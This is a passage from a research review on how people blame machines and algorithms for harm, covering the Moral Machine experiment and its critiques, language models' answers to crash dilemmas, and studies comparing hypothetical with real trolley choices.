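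Awad and Levine fear that juries will be lenient with manufacturers when both driver and car have failed, and that courts will then put too little pressure on companies to improve their cars. They point to the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, after which an unfounded rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for a forecast about juries, but the concern about drivers has other support. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, point out that people struggle to take over at short notice when the automation fails.

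### When an algorithm discriminates

In 2018 it emerged that a program Amazon had built to screen job applications marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2023), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues gave participants a story based on this case. In the story, either an algorithm or a human resources specialist at a fictional technology company rates applicants from one to five stars and systematically gives women fewer stars. Participants rated their anger, outrage and disgust at these actions on scales from 0 to 100.

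Among 770 Americans, outrage averaged 61.1 toward the algorithm and 73.4 toward the human, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. The team had first recruited 240 people and found no significant difference, so they registered a plan to add more. Checking a result before adding participants raises the risk of a false positive, but five further experiments on sex, race and age discrimination all found less outrage at the algorithm. The gap was smallest, at 0.26 standard deviations, in the largest of these experiments, which had about 1,500 participants in the UK.

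Bigman and colleagues believe that people see less prejudice behind an algorithm's decisions. Participants rated the algorithm as less prejudiced than the human (59.4 against 74.7), and once the researchers accounted for these ratings, no reliable gap in outrage remained. The algorithm's score was still above the midpoint, so participants did not treat it as incapable of prejudice.

As with perceived mind and permissibility, this link does not prove causation. The team therefore told some participants that the algorithm came from a company run by men and known for its hostility to women, and others that it came from a company run by women that paid both sexes equally. On a seven-point scale, outrage was 5.83 when the algorithm came from the sexist company and 4.96 when it came from the egalitarian one. It was 5.85 for a human and 5.52 for an algorithm of unstated origin. Attributing the algorithm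 to a sexist company thus removed the difference between algorithm and human, although participants may have been angry at the company itself.

A different manipulation, describing the algorithm as "just like a human being" with tastes and opinions of its own, raised its perceived prejudice from 46.4 to 59.8 but left outrage unchanged at 52. Greater perceived prejudice therefore does not always bring greater outrage, and something about a humanlike algorithm may have made readers more lenient.

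There is also contrary evidence on perceived prejudice. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster by Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), reported four studies in which 1,252 participants saw more sexist motivation in an algorithm than in a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so a difference between rival teams is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The details of the scenario probably matter more than a general rule about algorithms would suggest.

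### Explaining where the bias came from

Banks increasingly have to explain their automated decisions, and an explanation may affect how angry people are. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Matthias Forstmann and Isabel Sonder of the University of Zurich tested this with 310 participants, mostly university students in Switzerland. Each participant read two stories about a bank that gave loan applicants with foreign-sounding names fewer stars than equally qualified applicants with domestic-sounding names. In one story a bank employee gave the stars, and in the other an AI system did.

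Half the participants also read an explanation of the bias. The AI had learned from decades of lending data, from a time when people with migration backgrounds earned less and banks considered them less creditworthy. The employee had formed their judgement while working at the bank over the same decades. Participants were less outraged by the AI than by the employee, and less angry still at the AI when they knew how it had acquired its bias.

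The two explanations were closely matched, which makes the comparison fairer. But every participant read both stories, so many could probably see that the researchers wanted to compare a person with a machine. Transparency rules are supposed to help the public hold banks to account, and here an honest explanation made people less angry about the discrimination. (Whether lower outrage should mean laxer standards is a separate question.)

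Beliefs about free will might also affect the gap. People may be angrier at a person who they think could have chosen otherwise, and may not think of an algorithm as choosing at all. If so, the gap should be larger among those who believe more strongly in free will.

### Do people hold robots to different norms?

A crash or a biased rating is clearly a failure, but in a sacrificial dilemma, usually a runaway trolley, someone dies whichever option is chosen. Researchers can therefore ask whether people want a robot to choose differently from a human.

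Malle and colleagues reported in 2015 that people applied different norms to robots and humans. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), participants found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. They blamed the human considerably more for acting than for holding back, but blamed the robot almost as much for holding back as for acting. This fits Myers and Everett's finding that people expect artificial advisors to favour the best overall consequences.

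Later results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Komatsu in which neither the kind of agent nor its choice affected how wrong people thought the decision was. However, Bonnefon and colleagues cite a 2021 study led by Komatsu as support for the pattern Malle found.

Zhang and colleagues had 195 undergraduates read about a railway worker or an AI program that either diverted the trolley or did nothing. The students blamed the AI more than the human whichever choice it made, with average ratings of 44.0 and 31.6 on a 100-point scale. They did not judge the AI's conduct reliably more wrong or less permissible than the human's.

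More blame for the AI is not the same as a different norm. If people want robots to act where humans should hold back, the *difference* in blame between acting and holding back should depend on the agent:

norm difference = (human's blame for acting − human's blame for holding back) − (robot's blame for acting − robot's blame for holding back)

Someone who adds 12 points to a robot's blame whatever it does produces a norm difference of zero, while Malle's results imply a positive difference. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable norm difference, but only about 49 students read each version. Their standard errors imply a margin of roughly 15 points either way, so they could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

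In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, stopping the trolley required pushing someone off a footbridge. This time, participants rated pushing as less moral than doing nothing (37.5 versus 63.8 on a 100-point scale), with no reliable difference between the AI and the human. The researchers suggest that the push provokes an emotional reaction strong enough to keep people from thinking about who is doing it, though they did not measure emotion.

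Road dilemmas give better evidence against separate norms for humans and machines. In two experiments reported in *Humans, machines, and double standards*, participants judged human drivers' actions to be morally better than those of self-driving cars. In the first experiment, the size of this preference seemed to depend slightly on whether the driver sacrificed the person in the car or the pedestrians, and on how many pedestrians there were. These effects did not replicate in the second experiment, despite its large sample. The general preference for human drivers did replicate, and it shrank when the researchers made the car seem more human.

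Awad and Levine also ran a dilemma version of their crash story, in which the drivers let five people die instead of killing one. When control was shared, participants blamed the human 3.6 points more than the machine. The 2018 version of the paper, which included answers about the car's programmer and used a slightly different statistical model, reported no significant effect. Because the effect depends on such choices, it is not enough to establish a separate norm for machines.

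### Testing the explanations

The idea that people react to inferred intention best explains their responses to discrimination. A biased rating looks worse if it comes from contempt for women, and people see less contempt in an algorithm than in a person. A human driver who fails to brake usually means no harm either, so the lack of a bad motive doesn't make a machine seem less blameworthy than the driver. This explains why leniency towards biased algorithms need not extend to crashes, but not why people would blame a car driving itself more than a human driver for a crash.

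*Perceived control* explains joint failures better. People seem to think the human should have stopped the crash, whatever the car's part in it. But they do not simply blame whoever had the last chance to act. The machine that monitored a human driver had that chance, and its only job was to use it, but it scored 48.5, lower than the machine that did the driving. Participants may assume that only a human can really take charge, though the experiments on shared control did not ask them about this.

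Novelty does not seem to explain why people judge machine drivers harshly. Franklin and colleagues found that participants blamed drivers less in novel situations than in simple ones. Participants also rated the same situation as more novel when a machine was driving, so novelty should have reduced the blame on the machine. Unfamiliarity with the technology does not explain people's leniency towards biased algorithms either. Bigman and colleagues ran one experiment with 155 Norwegian technology workers, and those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at the algorithm and their outrage at the human.

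People might also aim their blame at *the makers*. This could explain why they blame a car at all, and Awad and Levine found similar scores for the car and its manufacturer. It is less useful for explaining why people blame humans and machines differently. Franklin and colleagues argue that if designers and companies shared the blame, a lone car should get less of it than a human driver, but the car got more.

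Whether a company attracts less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does depends on how researchers measure the outrage. In one experiment, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at the employer before and after participants learned of the bias. Outrage rose less when the company used an algorithm (from 23.6 to 64.5) than when it used a person (from 11.4 to 60.2), but it started higher, and the final scores did not differ reliably.

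When participants compared two discriminating companies side by side, they judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly (54.4 against 59.7). They also gave the company with the algorithm less credit for favouring women than the company with a human specialist (positive ratings of 41.9 and 50.8). Motive seems to matter for praise as well as blame, which is evidence for the intention account and is hard to explain by blame passing to the makers.

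No single explanation covers all the findings, perhaps because the experiments measure different things. Participants in the crash studies judge how far a driver is to blame and caused a death, while those in the discrimination studies report how angry they feel about an action. As Awad and Levine note, one can blame a forest fire for destroying a town without thinking it deserves punishment. A better test would exchange the two kinds of harm, using a hiring program that loses applications at random and a car that often fails to detect pedestrians with dark skin. If intention is what matters, people should be more lenient towards the car for failing to detect these pedestrians than for an ordinary crash, and they should show the hiring program no special leniency for losing applications.

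### The limits of written stories

Awad and Levine's fourth and fifth experiments used the same materials and questions, but the effect fell from 10.7 points to 2.6, which is a reason to be cautious about convenience samples. Zhang and colleagues' first two experiments used undergraduates with an average age of 19, who took part for course credit. Such a sample can show an effect among those students but gives a poor estimate of its size in the population. Many of the crash experiments also date from before 2022, when few participants could have ridden in a driverless taxi, and attitudes may have changed since.

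People who read a scenario also know more than the public usually does, because the text tells them, for example, that an audit found the algorithm biased or that both drivers failed. After a real crash, people hear conflicting accounts from the company, the police and the press, often with distressing details. Awad and Levine cite research suggesting that hypothetical scenarios mislead most about what people would do themselves and less about how they judge others, which is some reason to trust the blame ratings. But a juror hears evidence and argues with eleven other people before reaching a verdict, and none of these experiments included that.

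Most participants are also onlookers. *For Me or Against Me* instead examined people's reactions to unfavourable decisions about themselves, which might or might not have involved discrimination. They reacted less negatively when the decision came from an AI than from a human, because they thought the AI was fairer. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites earlier findings that even members of groups protected by discrimination law do not always respond negatively to algorithms that discriminate. People who trust an algorithm may never suspect bias and so may not complain.

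We also cannot tell from a rating of outrage who would move their account to another bank, join a lawsuit or pay to punish a machine.

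## The Moral Machine and other mass surveys of crash dilemmas

The Moral Machine asked people to decide in advance whom a driverless car should spare, whereas blame experiments ask them to judge a crash that has already happened. It also reached far more people than any blame experiment. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

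### The website and its dilemmas

The team put the website online in June 2016 and later translated it from English into nine other languages. They designed it as a "serious game". A player sees two drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes have just failed. The car stays on course in one and swerves in the other. Each outcome kills a different group of one to five characters. The player must answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the drawings.

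The 20 characters include a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, a male athlete, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session has 13 dilemmas. Two focus on each of six attributes (species, number of characters, age, sex, fitness and social status), and the remaining one is entirely random. In every dilemma, the program also randomly varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing on a green light, on a red light or where there is no signal. This makes about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone sees the same one twice.

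The two groups in a dilemma are often closely matched. To test the effect of sex, the program sets each female character against her male counterpart, such as a female doctor against a male doctor. To test the effect of numbers, it puts the same characters on both sides and adds one to four more to one side. The extra characters can include a criminal or a cat. For social status, the main analysis compared only executives with homeless people.

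### Estimating the effect of one attribute

Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a method that estimates the separate influence of several attributes that vary at the same time. The result for each attribute is its average marginal component effect. For age, this is:

effect = (probability that a young group is spared) − (probability that an old group is spared)

Both probabilities are averages over everything else that varies. An effect of zero means age made no difference on average, and an effect of one means players always spared the young.

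In an invented example, 200 players choose between a child and an elderly man. The program decides at random which of them is in the car's path.

| In the car's path | Players who spare the child | Players who spare the man |
|---|---|---|
| The man | 84 | 16 |
| The child | 66 | 34 |

The child survives in 150 of the 200 answers and the man in 50, so the effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The car stays on course when players spare the child in the first row or the man in the second. This happens in 118 of the same 200 answers, so the effect of staying on course is 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18. If the man had always been in the car's path, 84% of players would have spared the child, and there would have been no way to tell how much of that came from the child's age and how much from a reluctance to swerve.

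We can't infer the share of people who hold a view from an average effect alone. An effect of 0.50 for age could come from a population in which three-quarters of people always spare the child and a quarter always spare the man. It could also come from one in which half always spare the child and the other half ignore age, since the second half would still spare the child in about 50% of dilemmas.

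The effect can even point the opposite way from most people's preferences. Suppose 30% of players always spare the fitter person, and the other 70% spare the less fit person in 55% of dilemmas. The fitter person then survives in 61.5% of dilemmas, which gives an effect of 0.23 in favour of fitness.

### Worldwide results

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives all nine effects as numbers. The last column of this table converts each effect into the approximate share of dilemmas in which players spared the favoured group. Since one group in each pair has to die, that share is (1 + effect) / 2.

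| Favoured group | Effect | Share of dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

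Awad and colleagues proposed the three strongest preferences as building blocks for a discussion of machine ethics, or at least as topics for policymakers to consider. The third, for sparing the young, conflicted with the guidance of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which had already ruled out distinctions by age or any other personal feature.

The order of the list depends partly on how the team paired the characters. In the main data, a young group always faces an older one and a pet always faces a human. The team later added some dilemmas between similar groups, such as men against men, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, status, fitness and sex, leave the effect of numbers unchanged and increase the other three. The effects of species and age would then be about 0.29 and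 0.25, both smaller than the effect of crossing legally. The team argued that including them equally would make the comparison between attributes unfair, but the ranking in the table holds only for dilemmas in which the two groups differ.

An average effect also combines very different cases. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, a 2019 analysis of Moral Machine data, breaks down the choices between a human and a dog. When the human was crossing legally, players spared a homeless person 79% of the time but a criminal only 50%. When the human was crossing illegally, the figures fell to 61% and 37%. A car that always put humans first would follow the average preference but go against most players when the human was a criminal crossing illegally.

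### Differences between countries

About 493,000 players completed an optional survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues split them by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and found that no split reversed any preference. For example, both men and women favoured sparing women, though men did so less strongly.

Countries differed more. The team took the 130 countries with at least 100 players and used an algorithm to group those with similar preferences. Three clusters emerged:

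- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan and Taiwan, together with Islamic countries such as Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, along with France and some countries and territories that France has influenced.

Players in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status, while those in the Southern cluster favoured both more strongly. Southern players also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women and fit people. The preferences for pedestrians and for people crossing legally were about the same in all three clusters.

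The clusters mostly reflect differences in how strongly countries hold the same preferences. The algorithm used standardised scores, which show how far a country lies from the average country and can make a modest difference look like a disagreement. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) examined the raw effects and found that all 130 countries favoured larger groups, younger people and people of higher status. Japan had the weakest preference for larger groups, and the project's website gives it a score of 0.00 on a scale from the weakest country to the strongest. But its raw effect was 0.374, so Japanese players still spared the larger group in about 69% of dilemmas.

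Awad and colleagues also linked the preferences to institutions and culture. Players from individualistic countries more strongly favoured sparing larger groups and the young. Those from richer countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare jaywalkers, perhaps because they are used to people following rules. Players from countries with greater economic inequality more strongly favoured people of high status, and those from countries where women have better health and survival more strongly favoured women. These correlations were moderate, from about 0.3 to 0.5, and the team did not claim to know their causes. Countries with a strong rule of law also tend to be rich and individualistic, so it is hard to say which of these matters.

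### Whether forced choices create a taste for inequality

The Moral Machine gives players no option to say that a car should ignore sex. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this design produced the apparent wish for cars to discriminate. They asked readers to imagine a version that forced players to choose between black and white people. The results might well reveal a racial bias, but they would not show that people want to share the road with racist cars.

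They tested the objection by surveying 2,352 people from samples chosen to resemble the US and UK populations in age, sex and ethnicity, though older people were still somewhat under-represented. The questions dealt with one feature at a time and asked how the cars should be programmed. Half the participants had to choose, for example, whether a car should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other half could also choose to have the car treat both groups' lives equally.

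In a second survey, of 843 Americans from an online panel, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. The table combines figures from Bigman and Gray with others from their supplementary data, as Paulo and colleagues report them.

| Feature | Forced choice | Chose equal treatment, first survey | Chose equal treatment, second survey |
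|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 96.1% save children | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Sex | 87.7% save women | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Number | 99.6% save more people | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Equal treatment was also the most common answer for fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%) in the second survey, while 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who obey the law. In a third survey, 993 Americans chose between two cars. The first car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, while the second car's also depended on age, sex and status. Most respondents (89.9%) chose the first car.

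In their published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that players could ignore any attribute. Every dilemma varied at least two attributes, so someone who thought age irrelevant could have decided by the traffic signal or by whether the car had to swerve. If millions of players had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. Awad and colleagues accepted that players had no way to *state* a preference for equality.

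They also objected to the wording of the first survey. Its first two options mentioned killing, but the third, equal treatment, did not, although it could equally well have been described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. For half the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in the second survey, which did mention killing. The second survey used a different group of people, so the wording may not account for the whole drop. A clear majority still chose equal treatment for every personal characteristic in the survey, including age.

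The team's main evidence was previously unpublished data from nine sliders, which players could set after the 13 dilemmas to show how much each attribute should matter. The midpoint meant that an attribute should not matter at all. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, most favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The midpoint was the most common setting for sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving. It was also the most common for social status, although the same players had clearly favoured people of high status in the dilemmas. The team concluded that the dilemmas might have picked up a bias that players would be unhappy to see a car act on.

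The sliders may underestimate support for equality. Each started near the preference the website had inferred from the player's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that people may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. The team partly dealt with the starting position by looking separately at players who had moved each slider, and found the same pattern.

### What the two designs measure

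The Moral Machine measures how much an attribute influences a choice when other considerations compete with it, while Bigman and Gray's surveys measure how many people support a rule about one feature considered alone. When Bigman and Gray's respondents had to choose, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but players of the Moral Machine spared women in only about 56% of dilemmas. A slight preference is enough to decide a question about sex alone, but other considerations will often outweigh it in a dilemma that also involves a red light and a swerve.

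Someone writing a rule for cars needs to know which rules people support, and the surveys are more direct evidence of that. In both the survey and slider results, most people don't want cars to take sex, fitness or social status into account, but do want the number of lives at stake to matter. The results differ mainly on age. Most players set the slider in favour of the young, but only 22% of participants in the first survey and 39% in the second wanted cars to favour children.

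It is also unclear what participants meant by treating people equally. Paulo and colleagues distinguish a car that ignores personal features and stays in its lane from one that chooses at random. A random choice would kill the larger group about half the time, and almost nobody in the surveys wanted to save fewer people. Some participants may have wanted to avoid the decision or leave it to experts. A better survey would describe what the car would do under each version of equality and let participants choose.

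### Self-selected players

Moral Machine players chose to take part, often because they had heard about the website in the media or from friends. Awad and colleagues accept that their sample may not match any country's population and describe it as probably close to the internet-connected, technology-minded people who would be early users of driverless cars. The huge number of answers doesn't make the sample more representative. The standard error for the effect of age is only 0.0008, but it measures random variation and would be just as small if every player were a 20-year-old student.

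The team replied that the main results held when they reweighted the answers to match national populations, and that the clusters resemble cultural groupings known from other research. Bigman and Gray's first survey supports the results more strongly. When its participants had to choose, they favoured the same groups as the Moral Machine's players, so self-selection probably doesn't explain the direction of the preferences in the United States and Britain. The survey provides little evidence about countries where only a hundred or so people played.

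### Certain outcomes and rare events

In the game, it is certain who will die and who will survive, and the car always identifies the characters correctly. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. Paulo and colleagues consider a more general defence of unrealistic thought experiments, that researchers learn from the difference between people's responses to two similar cases. If certainty affects responses to both cases in the same way, it doesn't change that difference.

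That defence works for a question such as whether age matters at all, but it is less useful for deciding how a car should trade off risks. Someone who would save one child rather than one adult when both outcomes are certain might not accept a 10% risk to the adult to spare the child a 5% risk. They might also want the car to ignore age whenever its cameras could be wrong. The Moral Machine has no data on either point.

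Critics also say that such crashes almost never happen. The team answers that nobody knows how often they happen, since drivers who die can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one, and that society needs a rule however rare they are. One of the website's creators gives a more persuasive answer in *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, published in Behavioral Scientist. A car travelling between a truck and a cyclist has to choose how much room to leave on each side, and moving away from the truck shifts some risk to the cyclist. Over millions of miles, two car models could be involved in the same number of deaths, but cyclists could make up 80% of one model's victims and 20% of the other's.

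This shows that driverless cars do have to distribute risk, but also that the game is far from the ordinary case. If a player chooses to save pedestrians over passengers when one group must die, we can't infer how many centimetres that player thinks a car should leave for a bicycle.

### Missing options and public opinion

Besides equal treatment, the website left out other options, such as slowing down earlier, which a real car could often have done. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, a 2026 study of dilemmas that did not involve crashes, added a compromise and a reframed solution to the two original answers. People chose the compromise most often, and in many cases it got more support than either original answer. But they rarely chose either new option in dilemmas about safety and security in which they acted as an adviser. The results support the objection that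 offering only two options can misrepresent what people want, but they also suggest that people may prefer a decisive answer when human safety is threatened.

The philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project. According to Paulo and colleagues, he argues that quick answers in a computer game are not public morality, which develops through history, culture and argument, and that the law does not allow a car to kill innocent people out of necessity. Paulo and colleagues reply that legislatures can change the law, and that setting a general rule in advance is different from excusing a person who kills in an emergency. They also think public beliefs should count for something if researchers measure them well. Awad and colleagues never proposed turning the results directly into rules, although *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used the data to build a program that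 predicts how players would vote in new dilemmas.

### Language models on the same dilemmas

Researchers have since put the dilemmas to language models in writing. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested four models and found that they broadly shared people's preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups, but their answers were often more uncompromising. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models. The effects for species and number were above 0.9 in GPT-4's answers, so it almost always spared humans and the larger group. Some models reversed human preferences. Claude 3 Opus, for example, favoured less fit people and people of lower status. Newer versions of a model did not consistently answer more like humans.

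The most recent study of the original dilemmas is Takemoto (2026), *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. It covers 75 model configurations, almost all from 2024 and 2025. Takemoto treated the nine effects as coordinates and measured the distance between each model and the human average:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here *m* is a model's effect for an attribute and *h* is the human effect. Larger models came closer to the human average, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among smaller models.

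Takemoto describes a smaller distance as better moral alignment, but that depends on accepting the human averages as the target. A model that matched people on six attributes but ignored sex, fitness and status, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted, would have a distance of √(0.12² + 0.16² + 0.35²), or about 0.40. It would count as less aligned partly because it lacked a preference for executives over homeless people, which Awad and colleagues themselves suspect is a bias.

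Models' answers also depend on the role they are given. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, told three models to answer as, for example, a conservative or a progressive person. Human players with different politics gave similar answers, but the models' answers shifted sharply with their assigned politics. GPT-4o reversed its preference for people of high status when it answered as a progressive. A model in a political role may therefore exaggerate small political differences among people.

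Models also have trouble reproducing the differences between countries. Ng and Kasneci replaced the crashes with non-fatal choices about whom a robot should help first, such as three dementia patients or one. They collected 57,600 decisions from four models, in settings and languages matched to the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. The models largely failed to follow the national differences in the Moral Machine data, and did worse in Chinese and Japanese than in the Western languages. Giving them contrasting examples from different cultures helped most consistently. But the human data come from dilemmas about fatal car crashes. Ng and Kasneci did not put the new dilemmas to people in the four countries, and assume that the countries would keep the same order.

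## Choices with real consequences compared with stated opinions

People can approve of a rule for driverless cars in a survey and still refuse to buy a car that follows it. They can also rate an algorithm's conduct as outrageous but be unwilling to give up a dollar to punish it. Researchers have studied how far people's behaviour differs from their opinions by asking them what they would buy, putting them in driving simulators, and having them decide who receives an electric shock.

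### The social dilemma of driverless cars

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

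In the third survey, participants imagined riding with another person, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative in the car, they rated the morality of sacrificing the passengers above the midpoint of the scale. They then rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for a car that would sacrifice the participant and their relative to minimise deaths.

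In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, based on how moral each algorithm was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

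Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by making the selfish choice but everyone is worse off if they all make it. Here is an invented example. Every car has the same small chance each year of having to choose between its one passenger and ten pedestrians, and the pedestrians are all car owners themselves. If that chance counts as one unit of risk, a single owner's yearly risk of dying in such a crash is roughly:

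| This owner's car | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | 1 | 11 |
| Protects its passenger | 0 | 10 |

An owner faces one unit less risk in a protective car, whatever the other owners do. But if every owner buys a protective car, each faces ten units of risk, when they could all have faced only one unit.

Governments often solve social dilemmas by making the cooperative choice compulsory. In the fifth survey, average support for a law requiring the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario, although participants were more willing to impose it on algorithms than on human drivers. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

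Bonnefon and colleagues therefore worry that a law requiring driverless cars to minimise deaths in dilemmas could increase deaths overall by delaying a safer technology. Suppose the cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and the law would prevent another 100. If the law delayed the cars by one year, it would take a century to prevent as many deaths as the delay had allowed. The argument depends on how rare the dilemmas are, and on whether people would stay away from the cars.

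The surveys are weak evidence of what people would actually buy, because an intention to buy is still a stated preference. Participants earned 25 cents and had no car to buy. The questions also asked them to picture their own death, or a relative's, which a customer comparing prices and crash records may never do. The surveys do establish a conflict between two things people say, though the researchers warned that this gap reflected the very start of a public debate and might not last.

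### Dilemmas in virtual reality

In virtual reality, participants have to act within a scene rather than just read about it. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) used virtual driving and concluded that people mostly chose as a utilitarian would. Other researchers have found that people are more likely to sacrifice one person to save several in virtual reality than in written versions of a dilemma.

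*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) pointed out that nobody had checked virtual choices against real ones, so greater realism might not be why virtual choices differ from stated opinions. People in a simulator also know that nobody will die.

### Real shocks, or shocks people thought might be real

Bostyn and colleagues wanted to test people on a dilemma with a real victim. Students at Ghent University in Belgium first judged ten hypothetical trolley-type dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other one mouse. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned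 this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

Of the students who read the description, 34% said they would leave the five mice to be shocked, but only 16% of those in the laboratory did so. Facing real animals therefore made students more willing to harm one mouse to spare five, although a leading theory of moral judgement implies that stronger emotion should make people less willing.

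The team also tested whether the students' earlier answers predicted their choices about the mice. Students who had been more favourable to sacrificing one person for several were more likely to say they would press the button in the written mouse dilemma (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no link). For the real button the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. However, students who had been more favourable to such sacrifices pressed the real button sooner, doubted themselves less and felt less uncomfortable.

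It is unclear how real the choice seemed to the students. Afterwards, they said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Most had still felt very uncomfortable, and the results were the same when the experimenters left out the most sceptical students.

Other psychologists disputed the finding about prediction. Evans and Brandt (2019) noted that a significant link in one group and a non-significant link in another do not show that the two links differ. They tested for a difference directly and found no reliable one, but the experiment had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. Plunkett and Greene (2019) subtracted each student's rating of doing nothing from their rating of acting, and found a borderline link between the resulting score and the real choice (odds ratio 1.56). In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the experiment was too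 small to compare the two links but maintained that hypothetical answers had little value for predicting conduct.

Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley cases should not be judged by how well they predict behaviour. Researchers use them mainly to learn why the same person will divert a trolley but will not push someone in front of it, and this contrast would be informative even if everyone gave identical answers. This is a fair defence of using trolley cases to study the mind, but it does not support using survey answers to forecast what people will do.

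### Better evidence on prediction

Later experiments found a link, though not a strong one. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn and his colleagues replaced the mice with people and gave real shocks. Across two experiments, 794 participants decided whether to let two members of the research team receive a painful shock or direct it to a third. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted what they did. In *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

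Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. According to Bostyn, a person's first choice did not predict their second. A switching rate of about a third is consistent with this if one option drew about 80% of the choices each time, because two unrelated choices would then differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. Participants also gave reasons that the standard dilemmas leave out. Some thought that pain was easier to bear in company, and others did not want to be the one who picked the victim.

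Experiments can test real choices less painfully by using money. Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had compared hypothetical and real trolley problems before the mouse experiment, including choices about charitable meals for children. Bostyn and Roets replied that losing a donated meal is different from being hurt, because the children would have received no extra meals without the experiment.

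Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, gave 301 players a trolley problem with bags of money on the tracks. Each bag was another participant's $1 bonus, and the trolley would destroy every bag in its path unless the player diverted it. The players had answered hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier. Those who had consistently minimised deaths were more likely to minimise lost bonuses, and those who had allowed more preventable deaths were more likely to let more bonuses be destroyed. The link was weaker and only borderline for people who actively caused needless harm. It is impressive that the link lasted for years, but a dollar is a small stake, and destroying someone's bonus is not much like injuring them.

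On balance, hypothetical answers tell us only a little about which people will sacrifice one to spare several. They are also a poor guide to how many people will do it, since in the mouse experiment 66% chose to in the hypothetical version and 84% did in the laboratory.

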